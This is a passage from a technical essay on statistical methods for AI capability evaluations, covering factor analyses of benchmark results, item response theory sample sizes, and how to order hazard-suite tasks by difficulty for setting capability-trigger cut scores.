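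In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the largest principal component accounted for an even larger share of the variance, 90%. He collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but fewer than half of the scores he wanted existed. The 90% figure therefore comes from his main analysis of 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

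Newer models tend to be better at everything, which pushes this figure up. To remove the effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model's score was above or below the line. The figure fell to 77%.

The "G" in the title is Krakauer's name for the largest component, by analogy with Spearman's general intelligence. Its share of the variance rose and then fell, while the models' scores kept going up. The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as extended reasoning, coding and tool use. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share for later models was 64%, but that figure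 rests on only four models, too few to test.

Even when the largest component has a share of 77%, which seems to favor a single booklet, the order of difficulty can differ a lot between models. Suppose one task depends only on knowledge, and a second task, which is harder by some margin, depends only on agentic skill. The two tasks have the same discrimination, and both abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the proportion of models for which the second task is easier. It assumes that the two abilities correlate as strongly as five benchmarks would on average if their largest component had the share in the first column.

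| Share of the largest component | Average correlation | Order reversed, tasks half a unit apart | Order reversed, tasks one unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.71 | 26% of models | 9% of models |
| 90% | 0.88 | 16% of models | 2% of models |

These percentages are probably a little too high, because noise in the scores makes the abilities look less closely related than they are. But half a unit can cover several pages of a booklet, so a panel couldn't rely on the order of nearby pages if those pages tested different abilities.

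### Evidence for several abilities

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, far more than the other researchers did. The data were the models' scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose questions range from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. By far the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the question sets shared. It partly tracked the models' size, with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) accounting for about 47% of its variation.

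That factor's dominance depended on the scale of the scores. Kearns repeated the analysis after correcting the scores for guessing and applying a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the percentage scale. The large factor then split into two, with 41% and 37% of the shared variance, and the RMSEA improved from 0.088 to 0.062. Adding model size to the analysis made little difference to the split. Item response theory also uses a logistic curve, so the transformed scores are closer to the scale on which a panel would set its cut score, and on that scale the case for one dominant ability is weaker.

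Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 language tasks, such as classifying film reviews, summarising news and answering medical questions, and identified eight factors in the results. They chose that number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance, and they don't claim that it is the only correct one. When they left out a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared nearly unchanged.

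A stable factor can still be a minor one. The strongest loading on the factor Maimon and colleagues call social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the task that depends on it most. The factor names also need caution, because Maimon and colleagues used language models to write them from each factor's leading tasks. One name covers both a mathematics test and a test of faithful summarising, and a security engineer would struggle to describe a borderline model using such names.

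Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, come closest to the method a booklet would need. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, giving each model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis of the eight estimates for the 134 models with complete data. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32, far outside the acceptable range. Two factors accounted for 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three accounted for 77% and raised the CFI to 0.97, although the RMSEA never reached the level of a close fit. They chose three factors but treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

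HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give models higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and ability estimates from the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its ability estimates correlate negatively with those from the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more therefore tend to do better on the first two benchmarks and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, and these differences partly cancel out in an unweighted average of the three.

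These benchmarks measure behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses, and provide little evidence of how many dangerous skills there are. A developer can make a model refuse more or less without changing what it can do. There is also no obvious reason why learning chemistry would make a model worse at programming.

Krakauer reports trade-offs between skills. After he removed the largest component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. However, that component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero. That constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even without trade-offs. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate science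 correlated at −0.80.

Refusals could distort the order of tasks in a hazard suite. A model tested with its refusals in place may fail a task because it refuses to try. Tasks with alarming wording would then look harder than they are, and by a different amount for each model. Evaluators could avoid this by testing versions without refusal training, or by recording refusals separately from failed attempts.

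Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked their result on individual questions. They fitted statistical models with one to four abilities to all 5,055 usable questions at once, then tested how well each predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the predictions most. A third helped about half as much, and a fourth much less. Two abilities also scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity, so the finding of several abilities doesn't depend on summarising each benchmark in one number.

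Their results also suggest that even if a benchmark measures only one ability, its tasks may not have a stable order of difficulty. In each of the eight benchmarks, the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold and a standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model, so the curves of some items must cross.

### Why the answers differ

The number of abilities that benchmark results reveal depends as much on the models in a study as on the benchmarks. If five benchmarks correlate at only 0.3 among models of the same generation, their largest component accounts for 44% of the variance. Suppose a researcher then pools several generations, each better than the last by the same amount on all five benchmarks. If the standard deviation between generations is twice that within them, the average correlation rises to 0.86 and the largest component's share to 89%. The abilities are the same in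 both cases, and only the range of models differs.

Krakauer's 90% was partly an effect of this kind, but the figure was still 77% after he removed the time trend, which shows that much of the general component was real. The 77% is more relevant to a capability trigger, because a developer has to decide whether a new model is above or below the cut score, and the models it most needs to compare are of roughly similar strength. Knowing that these models are all far better than one from 2020 doesn't help to order the tasks near the bookmark.

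Averaging over a benchmark's items can also hide abilities. If two benchmarks each contain fifty knowledge questions and fifty reasoning questions, their average scores will correlate almost perfectly, and factor analysis will find a single factor no matter how separate the two abilities are. Haznitrama and colleagues worked with such averages. The leaderboard Kearns used also reports one score for BIG-Bench Hard, but when Kearns split the benchmark into its 19 question sets, the correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

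Small samples make both kinds of answer less reliable. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues identified three factors in 2023 from only 29 models, with poor fit (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26). In Krakauer's parallel analysis, which used seven models and five benchmarks, the largest component of random scores explained more than 58% of the variance one time in twenty. The 77% he found for the later group of seven models is clearly above that, but his evidence for a fall from 92% is less secure because it compares two groups this small.

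Parallel analysis also could not have found a second component in that group. A second component would have needed at least 36% of the variance, and the first left only 23% for all the others combined. The same is true of his full sample of 19 models, where the threshold was about 30% and only 10% remained. His results are therefore good evidence for a general component but almost no evidence against a smaller second one. This caution applies less strongly to the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found, because their sample of 156 models lowers the threshold a great deal.

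The way evaluators score answers can create factors too. The eight safety benchmarks sort almost perfectly by scoring method:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model acts as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

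Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the factors by content, and the opposition between refusing and over-refusing is hard to explain as a scoring effect. For the other two factors, their data can't separate content from method. A hazard suite could easily have the same problem if its biology tasks were multiple-choice questions and its cyber tasks were practical exercises checked by a program. Two factors might then reflect either the two hazards or the two test formats.

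### A separate booklet for each hazard

None of these five studies includes a suite of dangerous tasks in biology, cyber attack or autonomous operation, so their results apply to such suites only by analogy. The analogy is loose for long tasks because, as Krakauer points out, the benchmarks he used were designed for models working without tools.

Evaluators who doubt that one ability covers everything can sensibly start by giving each hazard its own booklet and cut score. Security engineers then wouldn't have to judge biology tasks, and a model that is strong in biology but weak at cyber attack would no longer upset the order of a mixed list.

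Sorting by subject doesn't guarantee that each booklet measures one ability. Five of the eight safety benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they loaded on three different factors. Maimon and colleagues also found that two tests of whether one text supports another loaded on different factors. A cyber booklet might contain both short factual questions and long exercises on a practice network, and it would then still mix knowledge with agentic skill.

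Evaluators could instead state in advance which abilities a harm requires and which tasks measure each one. Kearns cites several position papers that call for justifying the link between AI benchmarks and the abilities they are meant to measure. Evaluators could test their theory by checking whether tasks meant to measure the same ability correlate more strongly with one another than with other tasks. This test doesn't work for factor names that researchers choose after seeing the data.

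The best-known attempt to fit benchmarks to a theory of abilities failed. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac started in 2024 from a theory of human abilities and assigned the benchmarks to its categories, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Even with 591 models, they couldn't make the categories fit. They ended with a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance and a second factor that combined reading, writing and specialised knowledge. A theory based on how attacks unfold might do better than one based on human intelligence tests, but a few dozen models might provide too little data to reject a poor theory.

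Every split also leaves fewer tasks in each booklet. If sixty tasks are spread evenly over four units of the ability scale, neighbouring tasks are about 0.07 apart. The gap grows to about 0.21 with twenty tasks, and to about 0.44 with ten, after a further split into knowledge and agentic skill. Estimates of each model's ability also become less precise. Even if every task had a discrimination of 1 and exactly matched the model's level, the standard error would be about 0.26 with sixty tasks, 0.45 with twenty and 0.63 with ten. A suite can therefore be too small to support a split that factor analysis suggests.

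When several cut scores lead to the same safeguard, the developer also needs a rule for combining them. A filter on biology questions addresses one hazard and can depend on the biology cut score alone. Other safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or delaying its release, cover every hazard, so the developer has to specify whether crossing one cut score is enough to require them or whether the model must cross them all.

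Suppose each of three booklets has a 10% chance of wrongly placing a safe model above its cut score, and the errors are independent. If crossing one cut score is enough to trigger the safeguard, a safe model triggers it about 27% of the time. Suppose instead that the rule requires crossing all three, and each booklet has a 10% chance of missing a model that is truly above its cut score. A model truly above all three then triggers the safeguard only about 73% of the time, and a model that is dangerous in only one area almost never does. Averaging the three results could also miss a model that is dangerous in one area, because weak results in biology could offset an alarming result in cyber attack.

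For separate hazards, crossing one cut score should usually be enough, since a model that can break into networks is dangerous even if it is poor at biology. Within a single hazard, the answer depends on who might use the model. An attack may require both specialist knowledge and the ability to carry out a long plan, which seems to favour requiring both cut scores, but an attacker who already has the knowledge needs the model only to carry out the plan, and one who can do the practical work needs it only for the knowledge.

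## Estimating task difficulty from a few dozen models

Even if each hazard has its own booklet and a single ability explains the results within it, evaluators still have to estimate the order of the tasks from the models that exist. How much luck can distort that order depends mainly on how many models attempt each task.

### The smallest error a sample allows

The Rasch model is the most favourable case because the analyst estimates only one quantity per task, its difficulty. The unit of its scale is the logit, and a gain of one logit in ability raises an AI model's chance of passing a task from 50% to about 73%.

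Suppose N models of similar ability each attempt a task once, and each has a chance p of passing. If evaluators could repeat this many times, the number of passes would vary with a standard deviation of √(N·p(1−p)). For 30 models with an even chance, that is 2.74 passes. The expected number of passes also falls as the task gets harder, at a rate of N·p(1−p) per logit, or 7.5 here. A chance swing of 2.74 passes therefore looks the same as a change in difficulty of 2.74 / 7.5, or 0.37 logits. In general,

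standard error = √(N·p(1−p)) / (N·p(1−p)) = 1 / √(N·p(1−p))

With 30 models, the error rises to 0.61 logits when either 90% or 10% of them pass the task. With 1,000 test-takers who pass half the time, the error is 0.06. These are best cases, because the formula assumes that every model's ability is known, every task is equally discriminating and every result is independent of the others.

In an invented booklet of 50 tasks spaced evenly over 4 logits, neighbouring tasks are about 0.08 logits apart. The best-case error then equals about 4.5 places in the booklet with 30 models, and less than one place with 1,000 test-takers. The table gives the chance that two tasks end up in the wrong order, calculated from the formula on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. The percentages don't come from a study of real tasks.

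| True distance between two tasks | Wrong order with 30 models | Wrong order with 1,000 test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 44% | 18% |
| 2 places | 38% | 3% |
| 5 places | 21% | almost never |
| 10 places | 6% | almost never |

Even a large sample often puts neighbouring tasks in the wrong order, so the booklets for school tests must have many swapped pages too. Those swaps do little harm, since the two tasks are almost equally hard. Reversing tasks that are far apart is more serious. The booklet has 40 pairs of tasks that are ten places apart, and with 30 models we should expect two or three of those pairs to be reversed.

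The risk of putting two tasks in the wrong order is higher among the hardest tasks, where a bookmark for strict safeguards would probably fall. If 10% of the models pass one task and about 20% pass another that belongs ten places earlier, the chance of a wrong order is about 14%.

Small samples also produce ties. Under the Rasch model, if every AI model attempts every task, the number of passes alone determines a task's estimated difficulty. Thirty AI models allow 31 counts, but a task that none or all of them pass has no finite difficulty estimate. That leaves 29 positions for 50 tasks, so the organisers would have to order some pages arbitrarily.

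### Sample sizes for human tests

The same formula underlies a common guide for people who build Rasch tests, Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*. He puts the standard error of a difficulty between 2/√N and 3/√N, depending on how well the test suits the test-takers, and turns this into minimum samples:

| Precision of each difficulty | People needed for most purposes | Equivalent in the 50-task booklet |
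|---|---|---|
| Within 1 logit, 95% confidence | 30 | 12 places either way |
| Within half a logit, 95% confidence | 100 | 6 places either way |
| High-stakes use | 250 | |

The last column applies Linacre's precision to the invented booklet. A few dozen models would meet his minimum, and he considers 30 people enough for a well-designed pilot study. But he is concerned with matching questions to the right school grade, and one logit often corresponds to about a grade's progress. A question can be stable enough for that and still be twelve pages from its proper place in the booklet. He also advises increasing the sample by 10% to 40% if testing conditions vary, as they usually do when AI models have different scaffolds.

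Linacre's rule of thumb is easier to apply to a hazard suite. It requires at least eight passes and eight failures on an item for reasonable confidence that the item's estimated difficulty is within one logit of its stable value. With 30 models, a task would qualify only if between 8 and 22 of them passed it.

The two-parameter model needs larger samples, because the analyst must also estimate each task's discrimination. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* (a study of a personality questionnaire) cites Tsutakawa and Johnson, who recommend about 500 people, and Sahin and Anıl, who recommend 250 for a 30-item instrument and 500 to 750 for one with 10 to 20 items. For the three-parameter model, *The effects of item calibration sample size and item pool size* (Ree, 1981) found that reducing the error in ability estimates took at least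 200 items calibrated on 2,000 simulated people.

Most of this guidance covers samples much larger than the number of AI models available. An exception is *Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026), which simulates groups of 40 to 200 people taking a 20-item test. With 40 people and no missing answers, the software found a usable solution for only 42% to 46% of the simulated data sets, even though "usable" meant only that the calculation finished and gave finite numbers.

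When the calculation did succeed with 40 people, the typical error in difficulty was 0.64, compared with 0.22 with 200 people. Özdemir spread the true difficulties over 4 units, so an error of 0.64 corresponds to about three pages in a booklet of 20. The discrimination estimates were worse. No true value was above 2, but the largest estimate in each data set averaged 5.77.

Missing data made failure even more likely. When Özdemir deleted 15% of the answers and fitted the model to the rest, the share of usable solutions with 40 people fell to between 19% and 23%. Data from hazard suites will have gaps too, because runs crash and automatic graders fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had responses from 169 models on all eight of their safety benchmarks, but had to leave 35 models out of their factor analysis because the grader had failed on at least one question.

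Small samples can still rank test-takers well. In Özdemir's simulation, estimated and true abilities correlated at 0.91 with 40 people and 0.92 with 200. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, found the same contrast in a real exam with 549 candidates and 92 items. They recalculated all the difficulties from random samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were "quite unstable", but no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than 0.3 logits.

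An ability estimate draws on many items, and their errors partly cancel. Lunz and Bergstrom calculate that if 2% of the items on a 100-item test all shift by one logit in the same direction, a candidate's ability estimate moves by only 0.02 logits. With a bookmark, any error in the marked task's location passes directly into the cut score, and averaging over panelists helps only if they mark different pages. So evidence that a few dozen models are enough to rank AI systems, which most benchmark research aims to provide, doesn't establish that they are enough to order the tasks by difficulty.

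### How many models evaluators have run

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public ranking of AI agents on tasks such as web navigation, customer service and programming. Many of its tasks resemble those in a hazard suite, since a model has to use tools over many steps, though the leaderboard isn't one itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts 54 models across its nine benchmarks, with between 13 and 34 on each. The last column of the table applies the best-case formula to these counts, assuming one attempt per model and half the models passing.

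| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Best-case error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 45 | 0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 50 | 0.41 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 50 | 0.42 |
| GAIA | 21 | 165 | 0.44 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 102 | 0.46 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 33 | 0.47 |
| SciCode | 17 | 65 | 0.49 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 300 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 13 | 307 | 0.55 |

Adding tasks doesn't reduce these errors, because each task's error depends on how many models attempt it. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 307 tasks, but results from 13 models can separate them into only 12 positions with a finite difficulty, so more than 25 tasks would share each position on average. With one attempt per model, no task on USACO or Online-Mind2Web could meet Linacre's rule, which requires at least 16 results.

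The number of different models is smaller than the table suggests. Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models. This is sensible for comparing products, but the second setting adds less information about the tasks than an unrelated model would. Counting each combination of model and scaffold as a test-taker would raise the number to between 14 and 56 per benchmark, though many of those would be repeats of the same model.

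### Models that come in families

The formula assumes that test-takers are independent, so that one model's luck on a task doesn't affect another's. Pupils in one class share a teacher, but AI models can be far more closely related. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained on similar data, and other people then adjust the published versions.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) calibrated the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, on the results of 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and these represented just 50 combinations of base family and size.

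Paquin and Jain consider this harmless for the question difficulties, given such a large sample, and they have some evidence. When they calibrated two random groups of 500 models separately, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts models from the same base-model family in both groups. The high correlation therefore shows that the difficulties are precise for this collection of families, but a different collection might give a different order.

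Even when difficulty estimates correlate highly, their errors can also be large enough to change the order of tasks. Paquin and Jain's difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, so a correlation of 0.992 still leaves an error of about 0.2 in each group's estimates, equivalent to more than two places in the invented booklet. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* reports a simulation in which estimated and true difficulties correlated highly with 100 people, but it took at least 500 to reduce the errors to an acceptable size.

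Survey statisticians have a standard correction for related respondents. If a sample of N consists of families of m members, and the results of two members on the same task correlate at r beyond what their abilities explain, the sample is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent test-takers. Nobody seems to have measured r for hazard tasks, so the value of 0.3 used here is only an illustration. Thirty models in six families of five would then be worth about 14 independent ones, and the best-case error would rise from 0.37 to 0.54 logits. A thousand models in 50 families of 20 would be worth about 150. Adding still more relatives of the same 50 base models could never take the sample past 167.

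Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also drew many of their models from a few developers, with 88 of the 192 coming from Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google. But even the two most similar of the 134 models they compared got different results on at least 284 of roughly 5,000 questions. Some of that difference is noise, because a model doesn't always get the same results when asked the same questions twice. The median share of questions with changed results was 2.8% on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the scoring method was more sensitive to wording.

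### Priors for discrimination and difficulty

Small samples make a task's discrimination, the steepness of its curve, especially hard to estimate. Suppose the fifteen strongest of thirty models pass a task and the fifteen weakest fail. A steeper curve always fits this result better, so the estimate grows without limit. Nearly all of that apparent sharpness could be luck, and such a split is much more likely to occur by chance with thirty models than with a thousand.

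Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much of the apparent discrimination was real. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter formula to each half, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in the first half. Averaged over ten random splits, the discrimination of these questions in the second half was only 28% of its first-half value on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

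They then added priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data, under which very high discriminations and extreme difficulties were unlikely. With these priors, the 25 questions kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most of the other estimates hardly changed.

Errors of this size move tasks in the booklet. Suppose the fitted discrimination is 4 but only 28% of it is real, so the true value is 1.12. The task's true location is then 0.45 higher than the estimate at a response probability of two thirds, and 1.41 lower at one tenth. If 76% is real, the shifts are only 0.05 and 0.17. On these numbers, priors remove most of the error at both response probabilities.

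That is a strong reason to use priors, but the test was easier than calibrating a hazard suite would be. Each half contained close to a hundred models, about three times as many as the benchmark with the most models in the leaderboard table. The halves were random, so related models again appeared in both. Even with priors, the best questions lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination in the second half.

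Hierarchical priors need less advance knowledge, because the analyst estimates the typical difficulty and discrimination, and how much they vary, from the whole set of items. Each item's estimate then moves towards the average, and it moves further when there is less data on the item. This is called shrinkage. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) tested the approach in 864 simulated conditions and reported unbiased estimates with as few as 50 people, whereas the usual recommendation for the two-parameter model is at least 500. *HBMIRT* (Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht, 2024) also describes hierarchical priors as promising for small samples and presents software to make them easier to use.

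An unbiased estimate can still have large errors in any one data set, because its errors only have to average out to zero over many. A Bookmark panel reads only one booklet, ordered by the estimates from one data set. König and colleagues also drew their simulated people independently from a bell curve, as their priors assumed. AI models come in families, which breaks that assumption. The smallest sample in their simulations was also larger than the number of models on any of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks.

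Shrinkage can change the order of tasks when some have more data than others. Suppose 30 models attempt task A, and its estimated difficulty is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.47. Only ten attempt task B, perhaps because it is expensive to run, and its estimate is 1.7 with a standard error of 0.88. An analyst who assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would shrink A to 1.23 and B to 0.96, making B the easier task. The new order may be right, since an estimate based on ten models is less reliable, but the reversal comes from the assumed bell curve.

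The prior also assumes that the tasks resemble one another. If a suite contains forty short questions and ten long exercises, the average difficulty is close to that of the short questions, and shrinkage pulls the estimates for the long exercises towards it. Evaluators could estimate a separate average for each kind of task, but the average for long exercises would then be based on only ten tasks.

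Going back to the Rasch model would avoid estimating discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it in favour of the two-parameter model because the discriminations clearly differ, but their results make it more attractive than that suggests. The Rasch model did better on seven of their eight benchmarks under a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. They attribute this to the penalty for estimating between 200 and 1,300 extra discriminations from about 170 models.

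With 30 models, the case for the Rasch model would be stronger, because its error is steady, while discriminations estimated from so few models could take almost any value. A reasonable compromise is the two-parameter formula with a strong prior that pulls the discriminations towards a common value. Evaluators who use it should repeat the calibration with a weaker prior and check which tasks change places in the order of difficulty.

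### Adding older and smaller models

Evaluators who have too few models could add weaker ones, since hundreds of older and smaller open models exist and are cheap to run. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six benchmarks this way on 102 models from a public leaderboard, and the resulting scale ranked partly trained models better than plain accuracy did.

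Adding weaker models helps least on the hardest tasks, where hazard suites most need the help. A model with probability p of passing a task adds p(1−p) to the precision of the task's difficulty estimate, which is 0.25 when the model has an even chance. A model three logits weaker has a 5% chance of passing and adds only 0.045, so five or six such models provide as much information as one with an even chance. If evaluators added 70 of these weaker models to 30 with an even chance, the best-case error for that task would fall only from 0.37 to 0.31 logits. Adding 70 models with an even chance instead would reduce it to 0.20.

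Weaker AI models are more useful for ordering the easier tasks. A wide range of ability also helps in fitting the two-parameter model, because a task's discrimination is hard to estimate from AI models of similar ability. But using the whole range assumes that the formula holds across it. If the curves of two tasks cross somewhere between the weak AI models and the strong ones, including the weak ones will shift the estimated order towards the order that is correct for them.

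Older models can also change what the scale measures. They may fail a long exercise because they can't operate the tools, while newer models fail because they can't find the weakness in the system. If seventy of the hundred models are old, the estimated difficulty of the exercise will mostly reflect how hard the tools are to use, which is of little help in judging whether a new model crosses a capability trigger.

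Hofmann and colleagues point out a similar limit at the top of the scale. Their method assigns effectively the same maximum difficulty to every question that no calibration model answered correctly, and they recommend updating the calibration regularly as models improve. Adding more old models doesn't help evaluators distinguish the difficulty of tasks that only the next generation will pass.

### Repeating each task

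An AI model can attempt the same task repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts, which no pupil can do. Evaluators could therefore replace each pass or fail with a success rate over many runs.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration from pass/fail results with calibration from success probabilities in a simulation with 100 questions. Under the Rasch model, accurate difficulty estimates required at least 64 test-takers with pass/fail data, but only two with success probabilities.

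Truong and colleagues' simulation was generous because it gave the success probabilities a random error of only 0.01. For a task with a 50% chance of success, estimating the rate that precisely takes about 2,500 runs per model. They did collect up to 2,500 answers per question from 12 real models, but on 120 benchmark questions that a model can answer in a single reply. Few evaluators could do 2,500 runs of an exercise that takes hours, and Hardy and colleagues note that even a second run of the same model, scaffold and task is rare in their data.

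The simulated responses also came from the Rasch model. Each simulated test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly depended only on its ability and the question's difficulty, so two test-takers were enough to estimate the difficulties. A real model's chance can also depend on whether it saw a similar exercise in training or can handle a particular file format. Repeated runs of the same model measure these effects more precisely but don't average them out.

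This rough calculation separates the two sources of error in the estimated difficulty of a task that about half of 30 models pass. It assumes that each model's quirks make the task harder or easier for it by about one logit, a figure chosen only for illustration. In the last column of the table, the models belong to six families of five, and models in the same family have the same quirks.

| Runs per model | Error with 30 unrelated models | Error with six families of five |
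|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.18 | 0.41 |

When the models are unrelated, ten runs nearly halve the error, so repetition is one of the easiest improvements evaluators can make. Further runs add very little. When the models come in families, the error stops falling at about 0.41 logits, or five places in the invented booklet, because the sample contains only six families.

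Truong and colleagues argue that AI testing can gain precision from success probabilities, whereas human testing gains it by adding test-takers. They acknowledge that language models are relatively homogeneous and that difficulties calibrated under one set-up may not transfer to another. In their test with real models, they calibrated on eight of them and used the Rasch model for their main results, because the two-parameter model usually needs more test-takers.

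## Ordering tasks that no model, or every model, solves

More models and repeated runs improve the estimate of a task's difficulty only if some attempts succeed and others fail. When every model fails, the results put a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper one. Suppose thirty models of equal ability all fail a task. The chance of this is 23% if the task's difficulty is three logits above their ability, 82% at five logits and 97% at seven. A higher difficulty always makes thirty failures more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. Likewise, when every model passes, the estimate falls without limit.

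Software can avoid infinite estimates by adding a prior, but then the estimates depend on the prior. If the prior is a bell curve centred on the models' ability, the estimate for the unsolved task is 2.4 logits above that ability when the curve has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.5 when it has a standard deviation of 2. Every other task that all thirty models fail gets the same estimate, even if next year's models will solve one of them and nobody can solve another.

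Testing weaker models can show the order of difficulty among tasks that every current model passes, but not among tasks that every model fails. The order of the unsolved tasks matters more, because a trigger meant to give warning needs its bookmark at or above the ability of the best current models.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a demanding suite can lie above the ability of every agent tested. In its 250 defensive tasks, an agent (a model with its scaffold) has to find and repair flaws that the researchers planted in real open-source software. Eleven agents each attempted every task four times, and the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the results. They estimated that 66 tasks were harder than the strongest agent's ability, meaning it would fail each of them more often than not. When they refitted the model 300 times to resampled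 data, the 95% interval ran from 48 to 78 tasks, or 19% to 31% of the suite.

Every agent failed every attempt at 20 of the tasks. The fitted model gives the four leading agents a 77% chance on a task of median difficulty, the next two 61% and the other five 42%, so we can roughly estimate how hard a task must be for all 44 attempts to fail. If the attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that the task is at least two logits harder than the leading agents' ability, and that each of them would succeed at most 12% of the time. But if an agent's four attempts always had the same result, the 44 failures would count as only 11. The task might then be only half a logit above the leading agents' ability, and each of them might succeed 38% of the time. With a response probability of one tenth, the leading agents could already count as able to do some of the "unsolved" tasks.

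Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also counted an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocked it, so a task may be unsolved partly because models refused it. To order such tasks, evaluators need information other than the models' passes and failures.

### Human time

Human results are the most obvious substitute for model results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four security competitions in which teams break into practice systems to recover a hidden string. The organisers record when each team succeeds, so every task has a first solve time, the time taken by the fastest team. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Ordering tasks by first solve time assumes that whatever slows down the best human team also makes a task hard for an AI model.

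Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024 and called first solve time a strong indicator of difficulty. Without step-by-step guidance, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, and most attempts at tasks of 11 minutes or less succeeded. These results are good evidence of a boundary, but they reveal little about the order of tasks on either side of it. Because no model solved any of the longer tasks, the results couldn't show whether a two-hour task was harder than a one-hour task.

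Later models provided a fairer test, because the order was already fixed when they attempted the tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model passed about 99% of the time on tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% on those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% on longer ones. This match with human times is the best evidence that first solve time can order tasks before any model solves them, though only into broad groups. The evidence may be slightly weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks recent enough that the models of 2024 were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training, and a model trained in 2025 was more likely to have seen them.

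Within a group, first solve time is a noisy measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues point out that a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult, and that the fastest team isn't representative of the average team. The time also depends on how many strong teams entered the competition and which task they tried first. Models don't tire of repetitive work, so tedious tasks are likely to be easier for them than first solve times suggest.

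METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, orders tasks by how long skilled people need to finish them. Its "time horizon" for a model is the length of task that the model completes half the time. In METR's original 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues have since found that difficulty estimated by item response theory rises linearly with that logarithm. Each doubling of human time would then add the same amount to a task's difficulty.

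With a figure of 83%, a booklet could still have many tasks in the wrong order. If the remaining variation follows a bell curve, two tasks whose human times put them half a standard deviation apart would be in the opposite order for models about 20% of the time. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and a wide range strengthens any correlation, just as pooling several generations of models strengthens the general factor in benchmark results. Human time must therefore predict difficulty for models less well among tasks of similar length.

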